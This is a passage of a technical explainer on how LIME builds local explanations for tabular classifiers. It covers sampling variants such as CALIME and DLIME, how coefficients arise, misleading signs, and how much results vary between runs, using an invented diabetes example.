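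For tables, the problem is that the default weights are too similar rather than too small. With eight features, building them into the draws would only raise the chance of picking the patient's interval from 25% to 27%. Other versions of GLIME draw from a distribution centred on the instance, much as *sample_around_instance* does, and let the user choose its shape and width. Tan and colleagues tested GLIME on images and text, and only suggest that it would extend to tables.

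Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, tested GLIME on tables, using six datasets and three neural networks for each. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. LIME and GLIME both averaged 0.502. GLIME was slightly more stable. When the researchers changed the instance a little, the overlap between the old and new lists of top features averaged 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME, where 1 means identical lists. GLIME was also nearly as fast as LIME, so on this evidence it offers a small improvement with little drawback.

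HF-LIME, another variant, draws its rows from a ball around the instance.

### Keeping related features consistent

CALIME addresses the problem of impossible patients. Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) introduce it in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* with the example of a bank customer who is 24, has a high-school education and has just been refused a loan. LIME may compare this customer with an artificial one who is also 24 but has a doctorate, although few people that young have had time to earn one.

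CALIME first searches a table of real records for causal links, such as one from age to education. It learns the distribution of each feature that has no causes in the table, and trains a small model to predict each of the other features from its causes. When it generates a row, it changes some of the features without causes and then recalculates everything that depends on them, so education can change only if age does.

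In experiments by Cinquini and Guidotti, this made the artificial rows more realistic. On a table of 30 measurements from 569 breast masses, the average distance from an artificial row to the nearest real record fell from 0.340 with LIME to 0.298 with CALIME. On a table of banknote measurements, it fell from 0.188 to 0.085. R² on the breast data rose from 0.650 to 0.726 in their main comparison. However, LIME scored slightly higher for a neural network when the explanation used all 30 features (0.44 against 0.41).

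Khadka and colleagues also found a higher average R² for CALIME (0.612) than for LIME (0.502), but the results varied widely between datasets. On breast-cancer data, CALIME scored around 0.9 with all three networks, while LIME scored between 0.24 and 0.50. On credit and census data, LIME scored higher every time. This fits Cinquini and Guidotti's statement that CALIME works only with continuous features. The credit data had no continuous features, and Khadka and colleagues had to convert the categories into numbers first.

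Both papers scored each surrogate on rows from its own sampler, so the R² values come from different tests. CALIME's test may have been easier, because a classifier's outputs can be simpler to imitate when the rows cover fewer unusual combinations of values.

In the comparison by Khadka and colleagues, CALIME took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2. CALIME's stability score was 0.435, about half of LIME's. However, Cinquini and Guidotti, using a different measure, had found CALIME more stable than LIME when the explanation involved more than four features. CALIME also depends on finding the right causal links, and its search assumes that no hidden factor influences several columns at once. This assumption is doubtful for medical records, because how ill a patient is affects almost every blood value, and often no column records it.

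A more basic problem with realistic rows is that if education never changes without age, the surrogate can't separate their effects on the classifier. A model that uses only age might then get an explanation that mentions education. LIME's unrealistic 24-year-old with a doctorate would separate the two, provided the classifier's prediction for such a person can be trusted. Independent draws may therefore be better for finding out which columns a model uses than for finding out how it treats plausible patients.

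Burger's experiments suggest that for the second purpose, distance from the patient may matter more than broken connections between features. He replaced LIME's generator with copies of the 150 real training records closest to the instance. The surrogate's average squared error on other real records nearby was 0.0064, compared with 0.0172 for LIME's own rows. He then shuffled every column among those copies, which broke the connections but kept all values close to the instance, and the error rose only to 0.0066. LIME's generator differs from this procedure in several ways, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the larger error.

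Shuffling did affect the explanations, changing the top-ranked feature in 20% of cases, whereas simply redrawing the copies changed it in 8%. A surrogate can evidently fit just as well and still rank a different feature first.

Using real neighbours also requires access to patient records. DLIME requires them too, because it picks its rows from clusters of training data. Even with those records, a patient with a rare combination of conditions may have no close neighbours.

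## How the linear model is fitted and what its coefficients mean

Once the classifier has returned its 5,000 probabilities, LIME fits the surrogate to them, using each row's ones and zeros and its weight. The four artificial patients listed earlier now look like this, leaving out the six features that the classifier ignores:

| Entry for glucose | Entry for BMI | Weight | Risk returned |
|---|---|---|---|
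| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The surrogate starts with an intercept and adds the coefficient of each feature whose entry is 1. Its output is a probability for one class, which is class 1 unless the user asks for another, according to the LIME documentation. If a hospital's data use 1 for "healthy", a positive coefficient in the default explanation therefore means a higher probability of being healthy. With two classes, the explanation for the other class has the same coefficients with the signs reversed.

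### Which features get a line

The user can change the default limit of ten features, and the limit also determines how LIME chooses them.

If the limit is six features or fewer, LIME uses forward selection. It fits a separate regression for each feature and keeps the feature with the highest R². It then tries each remaining feature alongside those already kept, adding the best one each time until it reaches the limit. Choosing six features out of 30 this way takes 165 regressions. If the limit is above six, LIME fits one regression with all the features and keeps those with the largest coefficients, whether positive or negative. The R package follows the same rule, according to its manual, *Package 'lime'*. Both packages also offer the lasso, which the original paper used.

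The two methods can choose different features when a category is rare. Suppose a patient has had a stroke, as have 5% of the patients in the table, and the coefficient would be 0.15 for stroke and 0.10 for another feature, cut at the quartiles. Ranking by size puts stroke first. Forward selection puts the other feature first, because stroke affects so few rows that it adds less to R². To add as much to R² as a quartile interval, a category this rare needs a coefficient about twice as large. Raising the limit from six to seven can therefore replace some of the features in the explanation as well as add one.

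After choosing the features, LIME fits a final regression with only those features and prints one line for each, ordered by the size of its coefficient. It fills the available lines even if the classifier uses fewer features. The invented diabetes table has eight features, fewer than the default limit, so all eight get a line, including the six that the classifier ignores.

### The regression

The final fit is a ridge regression, which chooses the intercept b₀ and the coefficients bⱼ that make this sum as small as possible:

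Σᵢ wᵢ · (fᵢ − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ bⱼ²

Here wᵢ is the weight of row i, fᵢ is the classifier's probability for that row, and zᵢⱼ is the row's entry for feature j. The first term is the weighted squared error. The second is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and LIME sets its strength, λ, to 1.

Garreau and von Luxburg show that with 5,000 rows this penalty makes practically no difference. In their test, the coefficients shrank visibly only when they raised λ to 1,000. In the invented example, the default penalty reduces the coefficient for glucose by about 0.2%. The penalty has more effect with fewer rows. With 100 rows, the number used in the kidney study, it would reduce coefficients by about 9%. A very small kernel width also increases its effect, because the rows then have little total weight relative to the penalty.

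### A difference between two averages

If the surrogate had only one feature, glucose, least squares would set the intercept to the weighted average prediction for rows outside the patient's glucose interval. The coefficient would be the difference between the weighted average prediction for rows inside the interval and that intercept.

With several features, regression coefficients usually also depend on how the features overlap. If rows with high glucose tended to have a high BMI as well, the regression would have to divide the effect between the two. LIME's default sampler avoids this problem by drawing every feature separately. The weights don't create any overlap either, since each mismatched feature multiplies a row's weight by the same factor. Rows inside and outside the glucose interval therefore have the same mix of BMI values, apart from chance. The result for a single feature then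 holds for all of them:

**coefficient = weighted average prediction for rows inside the interval − weighted average prediction for rows outside it**

This is also what the main theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg amounts to, although it looks more complicated in their paper:

βⱼ = [p²c² · E(π zⱼ f) − pc · E(π f)] / [cᵈ · (pc − 1)]

In this formula, βⱼ is the value that the coefficient approaches as the number of rows increases, p is the number of intervals per feature, d is the number of features, π is a row's weight, and E is the average over artificial rows. The constant c is the average factor that one feature contributes to the weight, about 0.92 in the example. The average weight of a row is cᵈ, and the rows inside the interval have 1/(pc) of the total weight, which is 27% in the example. Substituting these two values into the formula gives the difference between the two averages.

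If the kernel width is large, all the weights are close to 1 and the formula simplifies:

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (average prediction inside the interval − average prediction for all rows)

For quartile intervals, the factor p/(p − 1) is 4/3. It is needed because the average for all rows already includes the quarter of rows inside the interval. The default weights are similar enough that this version gives nearly the same numbers as the full one.

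The theorem applies only to continuous features with equally likely intervals and a surrogate that keeps every feature. For the eight features of the example, it would take more than 10²⁰ rows to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the coefficients as a whole are within 0.05 of the formula. This requirement is far too cautious. In experiments with 1,000 to 5,000 rows, Garreau and von Luxburg found that results averaged over 100 runs agreed closely with their formulas.

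### The coefficients for the invented patient

The patient has a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 31. The classifier returns 0.70 if glucose is above 126 and BMI above 30, and 0.10 otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the artificial values are spread evenly within each interval. LIME actually draws them from a bell curve, so a real run would give slightly different numbers.

In the glucose interval from 120 to 140, 70% of the values are then above 126. In the BMI interval from 27 to 32, 40% are above 30. The average risk for each combination of intervals is:

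| | BMI up to 27 | BMI 27 to 32 | BMI 32 to 37 | BMI above 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose up to 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Glucose 100 to 120 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Glucose 120 to 140 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Glucose above 140 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The patient is in the bottom row, second column. Without weights, the bottom row averages 0.460 and the other three rows average 0.184, so the coefficient for glucose would be 0.276. Combinations that match the patient get slightly more weight, which changes the two averages to 0.457 and 0.183, and the coefficient to 0.273.

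For BMI, the average of the patient's column is 0.206 with weights, and the average of the other three columns is 0.277. The coefficient is −0.071. LIME's output would therefore include these two lines:

- glucose > 140.00: +0.27
- 27.00 < BMI <= 32.00: −0.07

The coefficients for the other six features would be near zero, each typically varying by a little under 0.01 in either direction by chance alone.

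### Why BMI gets a minus sign

The BMI coefficient doesn't describe the effect of lowering this patient's BMI from 31 to 29, because both values are in the same interval. Its minus sign looks wrong because a BMI of 31 is one of the two reasons for the patient's high risk, and lowering it to 29 would reduce that risk from 0.70 to 0.10.

The coefficient describes the difference between the BMI interval from 27 to 32 and the other three intervals combined. Only 40% of the artificial patients inside the interval have a BMI above 30. Outside it, the share is 67%, because everyone in the two higher intervals is above 30 and nobody in the lowest is. The artificial patients who share this patient's interval therefore have a lower average risk than the rest.

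For patients with the same glucose but a BMI in another interval, the lines would be:

| Label | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| BMI <= 27.00 | −0.21 |
| 27.00 < BMI <= 32.00 | −0.07 |
| 32.00 < BMI <= 37.00 | +0.14 |
| BMI > 37.00 | +0.14 |

If the patient's BMI rose from 31 to 33, the coefficient would change from −0.07 to +0.14, although the classifier would return 0.70 for both values. The sign also depends on the cut points. With a single cut at 30, the patient's label would be "BMI > 30.00" and the coefficient would be +0.26.

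The size of a coefficient has a different problem, caused by how the classifier combines the two features. High glucose raises the risk only if BMI is above 30, but LIME averages over artificial patients with a range of BMIs. By weight, 59% of them have a BMI above 30, and among these the average risk is 0.46 higher inside the glucose interval than outside it. Glucose makes no difference for the other 41%, so the average effect is 0.59 × 0.46, or 0.27. But the patient's BMI is above 30, so lowering their glucose below 126 would reduce their risk by 0.60.

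Garreau and von Luxburg derive a general formula for classifiers that multiply a separate function of each feature. It applies here because the risk above 0.10 depends on two conditions that must both hold:

- Glucose: 0.60 × (1.00 − 0.23) × 0.59 = +0.27
- BMI: 0.60 × (0.40 − 0.67) × 0.44 = −0.07

The number in brackets compares how often the feature's own condition holds inside and outside the interval. The last number is the weighted share of rows that meet the condition on the other feature. The coefficient for glucose therefore depends on how common a high BMI is in the data supplied to LIME. If only 10% of the rows had a BMI above 30, the glucose coefficient for the same classifier would be about +0.05.

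### The intercept, the surrogate's prediction and R²

The intercept, 0.20 in the example, is the surrogate's prediction for a row that matches none of the patient's intervals. Every entry for the patient is 1, so the surrogate's prediction for the patient is the intercept plus all the coefficients: 0.20 + 0.27 − 0.07, which is 0.41 when computed from the unrounded numbers. The classifier predicts 0.70 for the same patient.

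Here is the surrogate's compromise between the four cases, with the average of the classifier's predictions for each:

| Entry for glucose | Entry for BMI | Classifier's average | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The surrogate comes fairly close to all four averages. It is far from the patient's own risk of 0.70 mainly because the average in the first row is only 0.34. That average mixes patients with a BMI just above 30 and just below it.

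Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified version of LIME and found that the surrogate's output for the instance being explained usually differs from the classifier's, even if the classifier is linear. SHAP, another explanation method, divides the prediction into numbers that add up to exactly what the classifier returned. LIME's coefficients don't have this property.

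The local R² measures the fit over all the artificial rows, not just for the patient. In the example, the weighted variance of the classifier's predictions is 0.070, and the surrogate's weighted mean squared error is 0.054. R² is therefore 1 − 0.054/0.070, or about 0.23.

Most of the misfit comes from encoding the features as ones and zeros, not from the linear formula. Adding a term for rows that match on both glucose and BMI would let the surrogate fit all four averages exactly, but would raise R² by only about 0.01. Using a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of intervals, most of which have the same encoding, would raise R² to 0.71.

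The standard three-panel output doesn't show the intercept, the surrogate's prediction or R². LIME stores all three with the explanation, and a "verbose" setting prints the first two, along with the classifier's prediction. Without them, a reader who sees +0.27 and −0.07 next to a risk of 0.70 can't tell that the surrogate's estimate is only 0.41.

### What the theory guarantees

The example is deliberately difficult for LIME because the classifier combines two features. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME works better on simpler models.

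Their most useful guarantee is that a feature the classifier ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from random noise, however complicated the rest of the classifier is. They checked this on wine data with a non-linear model that didn't use the last six features, and all six coefficients were close to zero. The guarantee depends on drawing each feature separately. Samplers that keep related features consistent, such as CALIME's, don't do this.

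For an additive classifier, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's coefficient depends only on that feature's own effect. Suppose a classifier adds 0.09 to the risk if blood potassium is in the lowest or highest quarter, since both extremes are dangerous. A patient with low potassium then gets a coefficient of +0.06, whatever the patient's other values are. This is less than 0.09 because the comparison group includes patients with high potassium, whose risk is also raised by 0.09.

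The kernel width does not affect the coefficients of an additive classifier. The weights only change how much the other features count, and in an additive classifier those features affect both averages equally. If a coefficient changes with the kernel width by more than chance would explain, the classifier must be combining features.

Linear classifiers are the simplest additive ones. For these, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the classifier's own coefficient:

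LIME's coefficient = classifier's coefficient × (average value in the patient's interval − average value in the other intervals)

Suppose that risk rises by 0.002 for every milligram per decilitre of glucose, and that the average values in the four intervals are 90, 110, 130 and 180. LIME's coefficients are then:

| Patient's glucose interval | Average inside | Average of the other three | LIME's coefficient |
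|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 90 | 140 | −0.10 |
| 100 to 120 | 110 | 133 | −0.05 |
| 120 to 140 | 130 | 127 | +0.01 |
| Above 140 | 180 | 110 | +0.14 |

Doubling the classifier's coefficient would double all four numbers. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and it agreed with LIME's average results over 100 runs.

LIME gives patients with glucose values of 150 and 300 the same +0.14 because both values fall in the same interval. For a linear model, SHAP would multiply the glucose coefficient, 0.002, by each value's distance from the overall average, 127.5, and give the patients about +0.05 and +0.35. SHAP's numbers therefore reflect how extreme each patient's value is.

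These results for linear models don't fully apply to logistic regression, probably the most familiar "linear model" in medicine, though the guarantee for ignored features still holds. Logistic regression converts its weighted sum into a probability along an S-shaped curve, and LIME fits its linear model to that probability. An increase in glucose that adds 0.10 to one patient's probability may add only 0.01 for another whose risk is already close to 0 or 1. The effects on the probability are therefore not strictly additive, but they are nearly so if all the predictions lie in the middle of the curve.

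If the surrogate keeps every feature, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest averages its trees, so its explanation is the average of the explanations LIME would give for the separate trees. Classifiers with similar predictions also get similar explanations. If two classifiers' predictions never differ by more than 0.01 on any row, no coefficient can differ by more than 0.02, apart from noise, because each coefficient is the difference between two average predictions.

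### Important features with coefficients near zero

A feature that the classifier uses can also have a coefficient of zero, so a zero coefficient doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature. In the table for the linear model, a patient with a glucose of 135 gets a coefficient of only +0.01, although glucose matters as much to the classifier at that value as at any other. The coefficient is small because the average in the patient's interval, 130, happens to be close to the average of the other three. If the average of the highest interval were 190 instead of 180, the coefficient would be exactly zero.

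Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect for every feature at once by changing the number of intervals. They generated data with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, and explained a linear model at a point near the middle. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with the default four intervals, but all fell to almost zero with five, both in the theory and in the experiment.

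With five intervals, the averages for each feature are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. A value near the middle falls in the interval with average 0, and the other four also average 0, so the difference LIME reports is 0. With four intervals, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and there is no middle interval. A value just above zero falls in the interval with average 2.5, while the other three average −0.8. The difference is 3.3, so the model's coefficient is multiplied by 3.3 instead of 0.

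Quartiles protect against this exact case but don't remove the problem. Many blood values have a long tail of high readings, which raises the average of the top interval. The third interval can then be close to the average of the others, as it is in the glucose example. This is most likely to affect patients whose values are slightly above the median.

The same researchers' earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, also showed that certain kernel widths could make an important feature of a linear model disappear from LIME's explanation. That result came from the simplified version, which calculates weights from the actual distances between values. In the default version, the choice of intervals can make such a feature disappear, but the kernel width can't.

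### Artefacts on decision trees

A decision tree divides patients into boxes, such as "glucose above 126 and BMI above 30", and returns the same prediction for everyone in a box. Garreau and von Luxburg work out the coefficients for any such model. A box with a high prediction raises a feature's coefficient if the box lies in the patient's interval for that feature and lowers the coefficient otherwise, even when the box is far from the patient on the other features. The box's influence falls as the number of mismatched features grows, but only slowly at the default kernel width.

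They illustrate the problem with a tree that has two features and returns high values in one small area and nearly constant values elsewhere. LIME gave the features large coefficients at a point close to that area, as it should. But it also gave the first feature a large coefficient at two points far away, where small changes in either feature would not have affected the prediction. These points had only their interval of the first feature in common with the high-value area.

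The invented classifier is a small decision tree, and it shows the same effect. Consider a patient with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 20. The classifier returns 0.10, and no change in glucose could alter this while the BMI stays at 20. LIME would nevertheless print these lines:

- glucose > 140.00: +0.27
- BMI <= 27.00: −0.21

The line for glucose is the same as for the patient with a BMI of 31, for whom glucose matters a great deal. It correctly shows that artificial patients with a glucose above 140 have a higher average risk, but it doesn't explain why this patient's predicted risk is 0.10. The surrogate's prediction of 0.30 is also too high.

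Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible when there are many features, because a patient is then less likely to line up with a distant box. This helps only if the classifier uses many of those features. For example, adding 22 irrelevant columns to the invented table would leave the coefficient for glucose at +0.27. Garreau and von Luxburg also suggest calculating the weights from the actual measurements as well as the ones and zeros, so that distant rows count for less. For random forests, the same formulas apply to the smaller boxes formed by overlaying all the trees, but they suspect that in complicated models the local ups and downs of the predictions matter more than these artefacts.

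## How much an explanation changes when it is run again

LIME draws its artificial rows at random, so two runs on the same patient rarely give exactly the same numbers. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) argue in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that this makes LIME less suitable for high-stakes clinical decisions, where reproducibility is a regulatory and ethical requirement.

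An explanation can change for three different reasons:

- **A new random seed.** The seed is the number that starts the random draws. A new one gives LIME different artificial rows for the same patient.
- **Other settings.** A different kernel width or different intervals change what LIME calculates.
- **A slightly different patient.** Another reading of the same blood test may fall into another interval.

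Only the change from a new seed is pure chance, and more computation can reduce it.

### A new seed

The size of the chance variation depends mainly on how badly the surrogate fits and how many rows it has:

standard deviation of a coefficient ≈ √(e / (n · q · (1 − q)))

Here e is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error, n is the number of rows, and q is the weighted share of rows inside the patient's interval. In the invented diabetes example, e is 0.054 and q is 0.27. For the six features that the classifier ignores, this gives:

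| Artificial rows | Standard deviation of each coefficient | Typical length of the longest of the six bars |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.023 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 (default) | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

At the default setting, about three of the six features the classifier ignores show a coefficient of at least 0.01 in size, and the rest show 0.00. Another run gives small bars to a different set of features, often with different signs. A reader who sees "sodium > 142.00: −0.01" could mistake it for weak evidence, although the classifier doesn't use sodium. With 100 rows, the number used in the kidney study, the longest of these meaningless bars would more often than not be longer than the bar for BMI.

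The BMI coefficient of −0.07 also has a standard deviation of 0.007, so it is about ten standard deviations from zero and stays negative on practically every run. Even with 500 rows, it would be positive only about once in a thousand runs. Repeating LIME reveals which small bars are meaningless, but it can't reveal that the BMI line is misleading, because that problem comes from the intervals.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME give exactly the same explanation on every run. The small bars are no more meaningful, because the user is seeing the same chance result each time.

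### Repeated runs on census records

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation on a real dataset. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the forest fixed. For 120 people whose records the forest had not seen, Patel ran LIME with five seeds and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on random sampling, with three. Patel mainly wanted to know how explanations change when ages are grouped before they reach the model, and first had to measure how much they change when only the seed changes.

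Age's share of the total attribution typically changed by 0.44 percentage points between two LIME runs, compared with 0.09 for SHAP. Across six ways of grouping the ages, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. The feature rankings barely changed. The median rank correlation between two runs, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP, and the typical pair of runs agreed on the top three features.

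SHAP had the advantage of more computation in this comparison. LIME queried the forest on 5,000 rows per explanation, whereas KernelSHAP used 60,000 (1,500 combinations of features with 40 background records each). Chance variation falls with the square root of the number of rows, so giving LIME twelve times as many would cut its variation by a factor of about 3.5, which is roughly the size of the gap between the two methods.

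Patel also switched off LIME's discretisation in the main runs, because LIME would otherwise have grouped the ages itself. The coefficients were therefore slopes per standard deviation, not differences between intervals, so the exact figures may not apply to rule lines. The study covers one dataset, one model and one feature.

### How the measure affects the result

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, found LIME with its usual linear surrogate almost perfectly stable. They explained neural networks on eight datasets and compared repeated runs by cosine similarity, which treats each list of coefficients as an arrow and compares their directions. The scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.999, where 1 means the same direction.

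This is consistent with Patel's result, because a method can vary four times as much as SHAP and still vary very little. Large coefficients also affect cosine similarity the most, because it multiplies each coefficient by its counterpart in the other run and adds the products. In the invented example, glucose contributes about 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.073, to this sum, and a bar of 0.01 contributes at most about 0.0001. Random changes among the small bars therefore hardly affect the score, and doubling every coefficient in one run wouldn't change it.

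Several measures give very different scores for the same pairs of runs, here for the invented patient with 5,000 rows:

| Measure | What it compares | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top two | Whether both runs put glucose and BMI first | 1.00 |
| Cosine similarity | The direction of the full list of coefficients | 0.995 |
| Rank correlation | The order of all eight features by size | 0.58 |
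| Jaccard similarity | Features in both lists divided by features in either, with five lines per explanation | 0.56 |

The last two scores are low because six of the eight features have no effect, so their order is random. When an explanation is limited to five lines, three of them show features picked at random from these six. A reader can rely on the two longest bars to appear again in a second run, but not on the other three lines.

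### Other settings

Garreau and von Luxburg showed with their wine model that changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. They ran LIME 100 times at each of many widths, with 1,000 rows per run, and plotted the coefficients of four features. All four were close to zero at very small widths and settled at stable values at large widths. One of them changed sign in between. A user who trusted the explanation would have concluded that the feature raised the prediction at one width and lowered it at another.

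A coefficient's sign can change with the kernel width when a feature has opposite effects in different parts of the data. If the feature raises the prediction for rows that resemble the instance and lowers it for most others, a narrow kernel gives it a positive coefficient and a wide kernel gives it a negative one. Each coefficient can be correct for its own weighting, so adding more rows would not settle which one to show. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, away from the range where coefficients are unstable, and consider LIME's default satisfactory. Larger widths make the explanation less local.

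In the invented example, changing the width alters the sizes of the coefficients but never corrects the sign of the BMI coefficient. Ignoring the ridge penalty, as the width shrinks, the glucose coefficient falls from about 0.28 towards 0.18 and the BMI coefficient moves from −0.07 towards −0.16.

Preparing the data differently can also change an explanation. When Patel replaced exact ages with three broad groups, LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than it did between two ordinary runs. With five or ten groups, the change was no larger than the ordinary variation. Anyone who compares a single run before such a change with a single run after it could easily mistake noise for an effect. Patel therefore recommends first measuring how much repeated runs vary, which requires only a few more seeds.

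### A slightly different patient

Two similar patients can get different explanations even without random variation, for instance when an interval boundary falls between them. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured this separately by comparing each record's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data. For ordinary LIME, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 across datasets, and on every dataset it was lower than for repeated runs on the same record. Some of this difference may be justified, since a classifier can treat two neighbours differently.

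Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score called CIES for how stable an explanation is when the input contains small errors. They make several copies of a record, add random noise to each value in proportion to its size, and explain every copy. To get the score, they divide the average change in the coefficients by the size of the original coefficients and subtract the result from 1. Changes in more important features count more, with the top feature weighted twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change, and 0 means the changes were at least as large as the original coefficients.

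If noise moves the invented patient's BMI across an interval boundary, from 31.9 to 32.1, the score for that copy is about 0.63. With LIME, the score also reflects chance variation unless the user reduces it first. Văduva and colleagues tested CIES on customer, credit and staff data, so suitable noise levels for blood tests are still unknown.

### More rows or several runs

The simplest way to reduce chance variation is to generate more rows. Four times as many rows halve the standard deviation, and a hundred times as many divide it by ten. Garreau and von Luxburg encourage users to generate as many as possible. This is usually quick for tables. Khadka and colleagues measured 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per explanation, so ten times as many rows would take a second or two. Slow classifiers are more of a problem. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe an image classifier for which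 a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 altered pictures, and three runs gave visibly different explanations.

Averaging ten runs of 5,000 rows gives nearly the same precision as one run of 50,000 rows, as long as every run keeps all the features. If LIME prints only five lines per run, a feature may be missing from some runs, and averaging only the runs that include it would exaggerate its importance.

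Separate runs show how much the coefficients vary. Garreau and von Luxburg plot the coefficients from 100 runs as boxes, so a reader can see which ones lie on both sides of zero. In the invented example, the boxes for the six ignored features would cross zero, while BMI's would lie entirely below it. More computation would make the −0.07 more precise, but it would still be misleading.

### Two stability indices

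Other remedies from 2019 and 2020 start from the same problem. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, suggest running LIME several times and calculating two scores from 0 to 100:

- The **Variables Stability Index (VSI)** is the average percentage of listed features that two runs have in common.
- The **Coefficients Stability Index (CSI)** puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and reports how often the intervals from two runs overlap, averaged over the features.

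Researchers tested both indices on a model that predicts whether Italian borrowers will repay a loan, running LIME ten times on one applicant. With suitable settings, the explanations agreed and both indices were high. With a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, every run gave a different explanation, and the indices detected this. The check took about 11 seconds on a laptop.

The VSI depends partly on how many lines the user asks LIME to print. In the invented example, it is 100 for two lines, about 70 for five, and 100 again for all eight. The score can therefore be low just because the user asked for more lines than there are relevant features.

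The CSI can be high even when the coefficients are imprecise. With few rows, the coefficients vary more, but their confidence intervals are also wider, so they still overlap. If the intervals have the right width and LIME keeps all eight features, more than 99% of pairs of intervals overlap, whether LIME uses 500 rows or 5,000. Visani and colleagues warn that agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the explanation is close to the model.

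*OptiLIME* (2020), by three of the same researchers, uses these indices to look for the settings that give the highest stability while the surrogate still fits adequately. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested their own implementation of OptiLIME by cosine similarity. It scored between 0.968 and 0.993, slightly below ordinary LIME on all eight datasets, but ordinary LIME was already close to 1, which left little room for improvement.

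### Real records instead of random rows

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019), a method intended for computer-aided diagnosis, removes the random draws, so the same patient and the same training records always give the same explanation. It sorts the training records into clusters of similar patients, finds the record closest to the new patient, and fits a linear model to all the records in that record's cluster.

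They compared DLIME with LIME on three medical datasets, using a random forest and a small neural network for each. They picked one test patient at random, ran both methods ten times and measured the Jaccard distance between the lists of features, where 0% means identical lists. DLIME's distance was always zero. LIME's averages were:

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
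| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

This measure treats the loss of an unimportant feature like the loss of the most important one, so the figures for the neural networks may be less alarming than they look. In the invented example, a five-line explanation has an average distance of 44%, although glucose and BMI top the list every time. Each of the networks' figures also comes from a single patient.

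DLIME's zeros follow from its design, so they can't show that its explanations are good. It used only two clusters in all three datasets, which makes the "neighbourhood" a large part of the table. The hepatitis table had 80 usable records, 64 of them for training, and splitting so few into two clusters leaves little data for a model with up to 20 features. The explanation also depends on which patients happen to be in the table, so another hospital's records could give a different one. Visani and colleagues add that DLIME may approximate the classifier badly where there are few training records.

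More recent tests by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos support these doubts. DLIME scored a perfect 1.000 for repeated runs on all eight datasets. But when they compared neighbouring records, it scored lower than ordinary LIME on all eight, for example 0.72 against 0.81 on breast-cancer data, possibly because a small change can move a patient into another cluster. A clinician who ran DLIME twice on one patient would see no variation, and might not expect the explanation to change after the next blood test.

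### Prior knowledge and intervals around coefficients

Two methods with confusingly similar names, BayLIME and BayesLIME, apply Bayesian statistics to the problem. BayLIME, by Zhao and colleagues, combines LIME's result with an earlier estimate, called a prior. For a single feature, the calculation is a weighted average:

combined coefficient = (λ · prior + m · LIME's coefficient) / (λ + m)

λ is the number of rows the prior counts for, and m is the effective number of new rows. The prior can come from another explanation method or from earlier LIME explanations of similar cases. It stays the same between runs, so it reduces the random variation. It also makes the result less sensitive to the kernel width. In tests on house-price data, explanations with a prior were more consistent than LIME's, especially with few rows. Without prior knowledge, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME. When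 Bouyahia and Kalogeratos later tested it without prior knowledge, it scored between 0.91 and 0.95, below ordinary LIME on every dataset.

Zhao and colleagues write that a bad prior makes the explanation "consistently and robustly bad". Suppose the prior for the invented patient comes from similar cases with a BMI just above 32, where the coefficient is +0.14. If the prior counts as much as the new rows, the combined coefficient is about +0.03. This halves the random variation, but the combined coefficient describes neither group.

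BayesLIME keeps LIME's coefficients and adds an interval around each. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a record from a dataset of criminal defendants. With 100 rows, the intervals overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 rows one feature stood out. For the invented patient, the default 5,000 rows would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to −0.06 for BMI and −0.01 to +0.01 for a typical ignored feature. A reader could see from these intervals that the small bars should be disregarded, which LIME's standard output doesn't show.

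Slack and colleagues also derive a formula for the number of rows needed to reach a chosen precision:

rows needed = 4s² / (π̄ · (W / 1.96)²)

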